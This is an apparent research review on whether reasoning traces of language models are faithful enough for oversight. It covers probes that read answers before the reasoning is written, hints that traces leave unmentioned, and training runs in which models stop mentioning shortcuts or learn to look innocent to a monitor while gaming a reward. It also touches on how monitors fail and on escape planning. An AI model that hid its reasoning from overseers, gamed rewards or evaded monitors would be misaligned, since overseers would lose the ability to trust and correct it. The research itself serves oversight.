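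Whether intermediate states count as readable matters most for models such as Google's DiffusionGemma, which starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, instead of writing one token after another. Between revisions it passes on the current draft and one vector per position, a mixture of token embeddings weighted by how likely each token is. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates a bound on the model's depth. If the intermediate states are unreadable, the longest chain runs through all 48 revisions and the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times the 21,235 of the comparable Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so in normal use the higher bound would be about a third as large.

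To test which assumption is closer to the truth, the researchers kept the probabilities of only the eight most likely tokens in each mixture and made all the other probabilities equal. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. The same was true when they kept only tokens with a probability of at least 3%, and most of these tokens were guesses at the final wording at that position or nearby. The lower figure therefore seems more realistic, although an overseer would have to read several candidates for every position in every draft. Engels and colleagues warn that a model with a different design or much more reinforcement learning might use the same vectors in a less readable way.

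### Deep work and wide work

A bound on depth limits how many operations can run in sequence, but many more can run in parallel. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but adding pairs in parallel takes only ten rounds. Similarly, a transformer can compare the current position with every earlier token at once, or look up many facts and combine them, without using much of its depth. It has more trouble with long sequential tasks, such as following 10,000 instructions that each depend on the previous result.

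Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result from complexity theory that, under widely believed assumptions, shallow circuits can't solve certain general planning problems. Sheffield and colleagues argue that many of the most dangerous things a model could do, such as working out a strategy to escape its developers' control, would require a lot of serial reasoning, which a model of low depth would have to write down. This argument is reasonable for long plans, but the computation that decides an outcome may be short. Recognizing that a prompt looks like a test, or recalling that a tool's result is wrong, may take only a few dependent steps, and a depth bound in the thousands doesn't prevent a model from doing either without writing it down.

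### Answers that come before the reasoning

Recall also takes few steps of computation, so a model that only has to recall a fact may have its answer before it writes anything. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to solve.

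The researchers predicted each model's final answer from partial traces in three ways. First, they trained an attention probe, which uses attention to pool one layer's activations over all the tokens so far and converts the result into a score for each option. They trained it on openings of random length, so it had to work at any point in the trace. Second, they cut the trace off and made the model answer immediately, the same procedure used to measure forced-answer importance. Third, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and name the option the model seemed likely to choose, or "N/A" if the text didn't indicate one.

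On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, and the text monitor caught up only later. On GPQA, all three started low and improved together. The researchers summarize this by comparing how fast the accuracies rise. At each twentieth of the trace, they take the difference between the slope of the probe's accuracy and the slope of the monitor's, and average the sizes of these differences:

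| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If the probe's accuracy stayed at 90% while the monitor's accuracy rose steadily from 48% to 90%, the measure would be 0.42. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because the text continues as if the question were still open. In one example, the probe was over 90% confident of R1's answer to a question about the term "New World Order" before the trace began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

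The measure compares only slopes, so it would be zero even if the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout. The value of 0.012 for GPQA therefore shows that the two accuracies rose at about the same rate, but doesn't by itself show that the text left nothing out. It also doesn't show that R1 needed its whole trace. When the researchers stopped R1 on GPQA as soon as the probe's confidence reached 80%, and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. On MMLU, a threshold of 95% kept the same share of the accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens.

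The monitor's task was also harder than a person's would be, because its instructions were not to solve the question and to choose "N/A" when in doubt. On an easy question, someone who knows the answer could predict R1's choice before the trace begins, since R1 is usually right. So the gap on MMLU measures how late the text indicates an answer, which matters less to a reader who can also answer the question.

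Linear probes that read one token at a time barely beat guessing. On MMLU, the best of them predicted R1's answer 32% of the time, averaged over all positions, compared with about 28% for guessing and 88% for the attention probe. An attention probe trained on random labels did no better than guessing, so the real one hadn't just learned to answer the questions itself. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't encode its answer at every token. The attention probe succeeds because it can find the few positions that do encode it, which may be far back. The probe could already beat guessing while R1 was still reading the question. Pooling only over the tokens of the current step could therefore miss an answer that the model settled on before the step began.

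Smaller models settled less in advance. The probes' average accuracy on MMLU was 55% for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and 73% for one with 32 billion. Presumably the smaller models learned fewer of the answers in training and have to work more of them out in writing.

### Backtracking and the point of commitment

If a model already has its answer, phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider" might not reflect any real reconsideration. To test this, Boppana and colleagues separated out the MMLU traces in which the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end. For R1, 215 of 522 traces met this threshold. Gemini labeled the steps where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden insight. R1 had 2.0 of these per 100 steps in the confident traces and 4.5 in the others. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, with 5.3 and 9.6 per 100 steps.

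Reconsidering therefore goes with real uncertainty, at least when comparing whole responses. According to the paper's abstract, such moments occur almost exclusively in traces with large shifts in confidence. That is too strong, because a confident trace of 50 steps would still contain one such moment on average.

The exact timing is less clear. The researchers looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's confidence and checked whether the model reconsidered within the next ten steps. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a jump as in stretches without one, but on GPQA there was no such pattern. With GPT-OSS, the reconsideration sometimes came before the jump, and changing the length of the window changed the results a lot. In a single trace, the two can still match closely. On a question about Python 3, R1 first favored the answer that would be right in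 Python 2. The difference came up in its reasoning at step 38, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

To find the sentence at which an answer settles, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning traces and located the largest jump in confidence. In a 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model, this jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. They left out questions that the models could answer correctly without a trace, so writing helped with the questions that remained. The jump still came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace for a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% of the way for GPT-OSS, depending on the questions. The models often favored other answers for a while before the jump, but the answer rarely changed afterward, even though the traces went on to include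 more checks and hedges.

The researchers also changed a fifth of the numbers in one part of the trace. GPT-OSS kept its answer 95% of the time when the changes came after the jump, compared with 61% when they came before. This comparison exaggerates the difference. When the changes came after the jump, the model could still read the intact reasoning up to that point. When they came before, the researchers had removed everything after the jump, so the model had no intact version to use. The later text may also matter in a way that averages over finished traces can't show. If the model checks its work and finds no error, the answer stays the same, but the check would have changed the answer if there had been an error.

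### Watching a sum token by token

Results differ for arithmetic because the model has to calculate each value from the last. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", with three worked examples in the prompt to show how to write out the solution. In the trace, the model repeats both equations, works out that B is 5, puts this value into the equation for A, and ends with A=6. The researchers trained a separate linear probe on 10,000 problems for each combination of token position, layer and variable, and tested the probes on problems that weren't in the training data. They counted a value as available from the first token at which any layer's probe was more than 90% accurate.

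In Qwen2.5-7B, no probe could read A with more than 18% accuracy before the trace began. Accuracy for B reached 51% at that point, and passed 90% only at the token just before the model wrote the 5 in "B=5". A became readable only in the last equation. Eight other models with 3 to 34 billion parameters showed the same order. When the researchers added a variable that the solution didn't need, its value never became readable.

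Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching to test which positions affected the value the model wrote for B. Copying activations from a different problem into "B=2+3" in the trace changed that value. Copying them into "B=2+3" in the question had almost no effect in Qwen2.5-7B, though it had a weak effect in some other models. So the partial value of B that probes could read in the question had little effect on what the model wrote. One reason may be that the trace repeats the equation, which gives the model a fresh copy to calculate from.

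The paper concludes that the traces faithfully reflect the computation. The evidence is good for these problems, but the worked examples had the models write every intermediate result, so the experiment doesn't show how much they could do without that format. According to the Jacobian lens, Claude Opus 4.5 got from 21 to 42 to 49 at a single token.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found a similar pattern in tasks such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of some digit. The precise answer appeared only one step before the end. In most tasks, earlier activations contained some information about the answer, but guesses based on them were usually worse than the answers the model gave directly, without writing a trace. The paper describes this early signal as a rough impression from pattern matching.

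### Readable but unused

A probe that predicts a model's final answer may only be detecting the name the model is about to write. Just before the model writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it, whether or not that name becomes the final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this by giving Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and probing its activations at the token just before the trace first named a wrong candidate. A probe trained to predict the next name was right 97% of the time, while one trained to predict the final answer from the same activations was right 22% of the time, against 19% for guessing.

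The final answer was just as unreadable 16 tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but one token before, the probe got it right 86% of the time. This complicates the results of Kudo and colleagues, because a value that becomes readable right before the model writes it may only show that the model is preparing its next token. Their patching experiment is better evidence that the calculation happens at that point.

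The same objection doesn't refute *Reasoning Theater*. Han and colleagues repeated their comparison on MMLU questions with Qwen3-8B and a probe that pooled over the whole trace so far. This probe predicted the final answer much better than the next option the model would mention, beating a guess of the most common letter by 63 percentage points for the final answer and 23 for the next option. It was still 40 points ahead before the trace had mentioned any option. On questions that the model got wrong, the probe usually named the model's answer and seldom the right one, so it was reading the model's choice instead of solving the question. The researchers couldn't establish why the two experiments gave different results, because the model, the task and the probe all changed at once and their attempt at a matched comparison failed.

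Even when a probe reads the final answer correctly, the model may not use the information the probe read. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), for example, examined a model that inferred how much expertise its conversation partner had. Probes read this inference best at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect on the output. The same change affected the output only from about layer 36 onward.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects whether Gemma 2 9B will call a statement true or false. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's output was to each. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared in both lists. Deleting shared features changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied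 on and 1% for random ones. When the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were closer, at 12%, 8.5% and 1%. Features chosen for their influence on the output would be expected to influence it, so the more useful result is that the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features did.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a more direct check, in which removing the direction of the answer's token from the activations changed whether the model was right in up to 55% of cases. The effect was largest in late layers, where removing that direction also makes the token harder for the model to write. The result is therefore weaker evidence about a decision that the model may have made much earlier.

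Forced answers avoid part of the problem, because the model itself gives the answer. They show that it can answer at that point, but not that it already had the answer, since it may work it out only when interrupted.

The closest test of an early decision is in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). The researchers trained probes on the last token before the trace in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On three kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible, the probes usually ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case more than 90% of the time. On logical deduction, where writing helped the models most, the figure was only 69% to 88%. The researchers then pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more often than an equally strong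 push in an unrelated direction. In one case, a model that had correctly answered a question about Lionel Messi instead wrote that he was a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion.

In that case, the altered activations changed both the answer and the reasons for it, and someone reading the trace would have seen only a factual mistake. But Cox and colleagues changed the activations at every token of the trace, so they showed that this direction can control the answer but not whether the activations before the trace normally do. To test that, researchers would have to change only those early activations and then let the model write the trace without further intervention.

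## Does reading the trace systematically miss what decides the outcome?

The argument that trace-based oversight misses what matters most rests on four premises:

1. The computations that decide an outcome are smaller than the steps of a trace.
2. A trace reports only some of these computations.
3. Its omissions follow a pattern, so certain kinds of decisive computation go missing more often than others.
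4. An overseer sees only the trace.

Reading traces would systematically miss what decides the outcome if the traces tended to omit the same kinds of causes. With random omissions, an overseer who read enough traces would eventually come across every kind of cause.

Words can report the result of a computation without describing its parts, so the fact that decisive computations are smaller than steps is weak evidence that reading the trace misses them. A model may need thousands of operations to add 36 and 59, but "the sum is 95" still gives a reader what the later steps depend on. A reader does miss what decides the outcome when the model makes a whole decision between two words and nothing in the text reveals it. This does happen. Current models can perform thousands of operations in sequence between tokens, DeepSeek-R1 often had its answer to a recall question before it wrote anything,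 and Claude Opus 4.6 apparently relied on its own figure of 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned 492.

### Scale, training and concealment

Scale is only one reason a trace might omit a decisive computation. A sentence can state a result or two, and some of what a network represents has no ordinary word. If scale explains the omissions, more detailed traces should omit less. Traces should also omit computations that are very brief, or spread thinly over many tokens, more often than long ones, regardless of subject.

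Training can also cause omissions, even when there is plenty of room. If a reward penalizes certain words, the model becomes less likely to write them. These omissions should appear and disappear as training changes, even if the network's architecture and the length of its traces stay the same. A model might also conceal something because of who could read the trace, in which case the omission should depend on whether the model has signs that someone is watching.

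Most experiments on omission put a hint in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and check whether the trace mentions it. A model could acknowledge this hint in ten words, so lack of space can't explain the omission by itself. A model with many influences to report might still leave this one out.

### The case for the argument

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues collect evidence of three kinds of failure and judge what each kind of trace is still good for:

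| Failure | What the text contains | What it leaves out | Their verdict on such traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| rationalizing a biased answer | a derivation that ends in 4 | the answer came from a hint in the prompt | actively misleading |
| silent correction | a hypotenuse of 16, then a perimeter calculated with 13 | the recalculation | partly useful |
| hidden shortcut | carrying the one in 36 + 59 | a rough estimate of the sum | incomplete but not false |

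The evidence is strongest for rationalization. Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option was always in the same position. This lowered the accuracy of two early models by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the arrangement. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put answers into prompts and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In the example in the table, the model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. An attribution analysis indicated that it had worked backward from the 4 to an intermediate value of 0.8, which it presented in its text as a step toward the answer.

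None of this depends much on scale. The trigonometry derivation misstates where the 0.8 came from, and a true account would have been shorter. Silent corrections fit the argument even less well, because anyone who compares the 16 with the 13 can see that something is missing.

Only the hidden shortcut seems to result from scale, since the model combined two parallel paths that would be hard to convey as a list of steps. But it is a poor example, because Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its method only after answering, and the carrying it described probably never happened.

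Barez and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify how 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought used traces. Of these papers, 21.7% relied on traces as an account of the model's computation. Only 3.1% did so for safety purposes such as human oversight. Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using traces for monitoring, but verify them by other means before treating them as explanations.

### Is the omission only compression?

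Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that tests with hints count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A trace has to compress a computation spread over many parts of the network into a sequence of words, and the hint may be left out.

They gave three small models from Meta and Google questions with one of three hints: a professor's opinion, a piece of metadata containing the answer, or black squares that marked the right option in the examples and the suggested one in the question. Where the hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the traces failed to mention it. The researchers then put these traces through two other tests:

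- The filler test replaces the whole trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. More than 20% of the traces passed in many settings, and 60% in one.
- The unlearning test trains the model to forget one step at a time. A trace counts as faithful if forgetting any one step changes the answer that the model gives without a trace. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the traces passed with every hint and every set of questions.

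These tests measure whether the content of the trace matters to the answer, but an overseer wants to know whether the answer came from the hint. A trace that argues persuasively for the hinted option could pass both tests without mentioning the hint. The unlearning test is also easy to pass because one step is enough. It applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, and so didn't need the trace.

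Zaman and Srivastava also report that the chance of finding a mention of the hint rises to as much as 90% with a larger budget. Their abstract attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but the extra budget bought more traces, not longer ones. For each question they sampled 128 traces. If $n$ of these gave the hinted answer and $c$ of those $n$ mentioned the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ traces mentions it is

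$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the questions. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 at $k = 16$. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and with the other two hints the score hardly rose for any of the three.

A score of 0.9 is possible even if each trace has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, because the chance that at least one of 16 independent traces mentions it is then $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.9$. An overseer normally has only the trace that led to the action, so 13% is the relevant figure.

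The rising scores don't establish compression either. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a steady rise fits incomplete reporting rather than faithfulness that occurs at random, but the score rises with $k$ whenever the chance of a mention is above zero. The flat curves for the other hints could reflect very low chances of a mention. The language model that looked for mentions had a precision of 36%, so nearly two-thirds of the mentions it reported were false, and each additional trace adds another chance of a false one. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the filler and unlearning tests on traces without any of the hint's words, but that check doesn't cover this score.

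Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can act. Let $x$ be the plain question and $c$ the trace the model writes for it, let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the trace written for that, and let $p_h$ be the probability of the hinted answer. Then

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

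Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% when the model gets the plain question and the trace it wrote for that question. If adding the hint to the question while keeping the same trace raises the probability to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If keeping the plain question but using the trace the model wrote with the hint raises it from 10% to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points.

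With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all sets of questions, and in some cases it was larger than the direct effect. The traces didn't mention the hint, but the hint changed the arguments in them, and those arguments affected the answer rather than just justifying one the model had already chosen.

This is only partly reassuring for an overseer, who could check the slanted arguments and might find them weak, but wouldn't learn why the model made them. It also makes scale a less likely explanation. The influence passed through the text, and the traces had enough room to argue for an option but left out a short clause about the professor. Barez and colleagues accept that tests with hints can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

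### How much activations could add to the text

The argument assumes that the activations contain something about the outcome that the trace lacks. Information theory gives a way to measure this. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, consider an overseer who has to predict some property $Y$ of a model's output, such as whether its code cheats on the tests. Let $X$ be the prompt and $Z$ the trace. They prove that reading the trace as well as the prompt can raise the accuracy of an ideal overseer by at most

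$$\sqrt{2\,I(Y; Z \mid X)}$$

Here $I$ is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which the trace reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already knows the prompt. The same reasoning applies to an ideal overseer who also reads the activations. If $A$ stands for the activations, then

$$\text{accuracy}(X, Z, A) - \text{accuracy}(X, Z) \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y; A \mid X, Z)}$$

Suppose 100 traces read alike, but 10 of them end in code that cheats. Someone who has only the text does best by always guessing "no cheating", which is right 90 times. If the activations reveal the cheating perfectly, the accuracy rises by 10 percentage points, to 100%. The information they add is

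$$-0.1 \ln 0.1 - 0.9 \ln 0.9 \approx 0.325$$

and the bound is $\sqrt{0.65} \approx 0.81$, or 81 points, so it is very loose in this case. It becomes useful when the activations add little. If they add 0.005, the gain can't exceed 10 points.

Extra information may also not improve accuracy. Suppose an activation only sorts the traces into two equal groups, with cheating rates of 5% and 15%. The activation adds about 0.014 nats of information, but "no cheating" remains the best guess for both groups. An overseer could still use the activation to decide which group to inspect first.

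The number of activations doesn't appear in the bound, so the granularity mismatch can't establish by itself that an overseer is missing anything.

Access to the activations helps only overseers who can't recompute them from the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a monitor that knew the model's weights could compute the activations from the transcript, so it would learn nothing new from seeing them.

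Real overseers also fall short of the ideal reader of text. Anwar and colleagues divide their errors into two parts. The information gap is error from misunderstanding what this particular model will do after writing such a trace. Elicitation error is error from misjudging the output even when the overseer can predict it. A copy of the monitored model has no information gap when it acts as overseer, because it can predict its own outputs. They expect elicitation error to dominate at present because current models are not good at encoding their reasoning. If they are right, many of today's misses come from misreading the trace, and a better monitor could avoid them.

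Their analysis covers properties of the output, such as whether a model's code cheats. They are unsure whether it extends to properties of the computation, such as whether the model chose an answer because of a professor's opinion. Most tests of omission concern causes of this kind.

### Hints that appear nowhere

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, counted how often models acknowledge, in the trace and in the answer, a misleading hint they were given. Twelve open-weight reasoning models answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and gave the hinted wrong answer 10,506 times.

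| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| trace and answer | 32.4% |
| trace only | 55.4% |
| answer only | 0.5% |
| neither | 11.8% |

Someone who reads the traces would find the keywords in about 88% of cases, compared with 33% for someone who reads only the answers. GPT-OSS-120B's traces contained them in 93% of its 819 cases, and its answers never did. Scale can't explain why the answers omit these words, since the same models had just written them in their traces.

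The 11.8% figure probably underestimates what traces omit. Young counted a hint as acknowledged if the text contained words such as "source", "pattern" or "evaluation", which can easily occur for other reasons in a trace of several thousand tokens. For hints from a professor, the keywords were missing from both texts in only 2.4% of cases, but in Young's companion study of the same data, a language model read the traces and judged only 53.9% of them faithful. Another error works in the opposite direction, because Young counted a case as influenced if the model gave the hinted wrong answer, and some models would have chosen that answer anyway.

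The omission rate varied by kind of hint. Visual-pattern hints went unmentioned in 38% of cases, though there were only 186 of these. Hints that involved improperly obtained information or the model's own earlier answers went unmentioned in about 17%. This supports the premise that omissions follow a pattern, but Young didn't measure how much computation each kind of hint required, so the results don't show whether omissions are related to the amount of computation.

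### Influences missing from necessary traces

If a model could have answered without a trace, it may have chosen the answer first and written the reasons afterward. Some researchers have therefore expected traces to be reliable when a task requires them. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, using difficult tasks such as diagnosing a patient from symptoms, laboratory values and personal details.

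They sampled many traces with a detail such as the patient's sex in the record, and many without it. If $p_1$ is the share of right diagnoses with the detail and $p_0$ the share without it, the detail must have influenced at least this fraction of the right diagnoses:

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Suppose the model diagnoses 50 out of 100 cases correctly when the record states the patient's sex and 40 when it doesn't. At least 10 of the 50 correct diagnoses depended on the stated sex, so $R = 10/50 = 0.2$. The monitorability score is the share of traces that acknowledge the influence divided by $R$, capped at 1. If 1% of traces acknowledge it, the score is $0.01/0.2 = 0.05$. The researchers counted a trace as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without one.

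Among correct diagnoses that the model could reach only with the trace, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% and a clinical detail at least 24%. The traces almost never acknowledged either influence. The model can't have chosen these diagnoses before writing the trace and then justified them, because it couldn't yet get them right. But it could have settled on a diagnosis partway through the trace and used the rest to justify it.

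Bürger and colleagues explain the failures by distinguishing what the trace is necessary for. A model might need the trace to convert laboratory values into familiar units, and then take the patient's age into account in a single pass through its layers. The trace would be necessary for the diagnosis but not for processing the age. They rank cases by how closely the influence is tied to the trace:

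| Level | The trace is necessary for |
|---|---|
| 0 | possibly nothing |
| 1 | reaching the answer |
| 2 | processing the influence, perhaps as a slight bias in many tokens |
| 3.m | at least $m$ consecutive passes devoted mainly to the influence |

Bürger and colleagues found failures at levels 0, 1 and 2, and expect traces to become reliable at level 3.m once $m$ is large enough. If so, omissions would depend on scale. Overseers would miss influences that take effect within a few tokens or bias many tokens slightly, but would notice those that need a long stretch of reasoning. This is the clearest version of the argument from scale, but it is still a hypothesis. Monitors caught almost everything in earlier experiments by Emmons and colleagues, and Bürger and colleagues think it very likely that those tasks reached level 3.m, but nobody measured $m$.

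Concealment probably doesn't explain why the trace omits the clinical detail. A model might have learned not to attribute a diagnosis to a patient's sex, but there is no obvious reason it would have learned to hide ordinary medical evidence. Compression is a more plausible explanation here than in the tests with hints, because many facts in a patient's record affect the diagnosis and a readable trace can't mention them all. But a detail responsible for a quarter of the correct diagnoses should be among the first that a good summary includes.

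### Correct answers with invalid traces

Natural-language traces are hard to check mechanically, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) trained small models (124 million parameters) on artificial arithmetic problems where a program can check every step. A problem might give the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of organs of each type in a manatee, then ask how many organs the marsh contains. The trace defines one quantity per sentence and calculates it from earlier ones.

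On problems no longer than those in training, nearly every correct answer came with a valid trace. On the hardest problems, which were about 1.5 times as long as the longest in training, 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of these invalid traces had no formatting or arithmetic errors and were invalid only because a step used the wrong quantities.

A trace can be an invalid derivation and still accurately record what the model did. Suppose the right step adds 21 salivary glands to 18 other organs, but the model adds the number of manatees, which is also 21. The answer is correct even though the step is invalid, and the text may describe exactly what the model did. Puduppully and colleagues state that their experiments don't measure whether traces are faithful.

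They also trained models on traces in which a tenth of the sentences had their words shuffled. None of these models' own traces passed the check, but their accuracy on the hardest problems was 60.1%, compared with 58.0% after training on intact traces, so a trace can evidently help a model without being a valid argument.

The results suggest that scale does not explain every defect. These traces were about as detailed as the problems allowed, with a separate sentence for each quantity, but they still became unreliable when the problems got harder. An overseer who has found traces accurate on familiar tasks should expect them to be less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

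### Omissions that training causes

Training can change what a trace leaves out while the granularity mismatch stays the same. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of training and 36.4% at the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

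Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, with these consequences:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| shortcuts the trace mentions | 89 | 80 |
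| shortcuts the trace doesn't mention | 11 | 46 |

The number of silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, though a careful reader could still have found most shortcuts in the text.

In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause. The experiment was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the percentages may not carry over to others. But it shows that a model can stop reporting what it does without any change in the scale of its computation. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

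Anwar and colleagues found that traces can become less informative even when nobody penalizes them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a reward that depended only on the answer and was the same for any negative number as for the right answer. The model learned to write a plausible solution and then give a negative number. The accuracy of a monitor that read the traces fell sharply, and it fell further when the researchers added a reward for looking innocent to the monitor.

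Another language model rated the final traces from 0 to 4 for coverage, meaning how completely the text explains the route to the answer. On the mathematics problems, the reward for looking innocent raised coverage from 2.1 to 3.3 but made the monitor less accurate, so a trace can seem more complete while being less useful to an overseer.

Training can also reduce omissions. Anwar and colleagues kept the reward for traces that looked innocent and added one for traces that made the model's own output easier to predict. Coverage rose from 1.0 to 2.5 when the task was translating mathematical statements into code for a proof checker. It rose from 1.7 to 2.6 in a programming task, where the model also stopped cheating. No reward could have added content that was too fine-grained for words, so at least in these tasks, much of what the traces left out could have been written down.

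### What else an overseer can see

Whether an overseer sees only the trace depends on how people choose to set up oversight. Overseers usually also have the prompt, the answer and a record of the model's actions, and a company can read its own model's activations. In the rigged tool case, anyone who compared the tool's output with the model's answer would have noticed that 492 had become 491.

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared monitors that read text with probes that read activations. They fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter models to exploit hints containing the correct answer. A monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer, without seeing what the model would have answered otherwise.

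Probes on the activations at the answer's tokens gave the most consistent results. On school arithmetic, monitors that read the trace could do just as well, because the trace often led to a different number from the answer. On questions about everyday knowledge, these monitors did worse than the probes. Several lines of reasoning can support the same everyday answer, so a trace written to fit the hint need not conflict with the answer. The traces were short in both tasks, so the difference comes from how tightly the right answer constrains the reasoning, and there is little support for explaining it by scale.

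The probes' advantage may also have little to do with detecting the hint's influence. After fine-tuning, the models gave the correct answer almost every time they received the hint. The hint had therefore changed the answer in nearly every case where the model would otherwise have been wrong. A probe could do well by recognizing questions that are difficult for the model, without detecting anything about how the model used the hint.

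Overseers can also find hidden influences by changing the prompt, as Bürger and colleagues did when they removed the patient's sex from the record and sampled new diagnoses. This doesn't require access to activations and works even if every trace omits the influence. But it takes many samples and finds only influences that someone has thought to test. It also shows how often a detail matters, but not which responses it affected.
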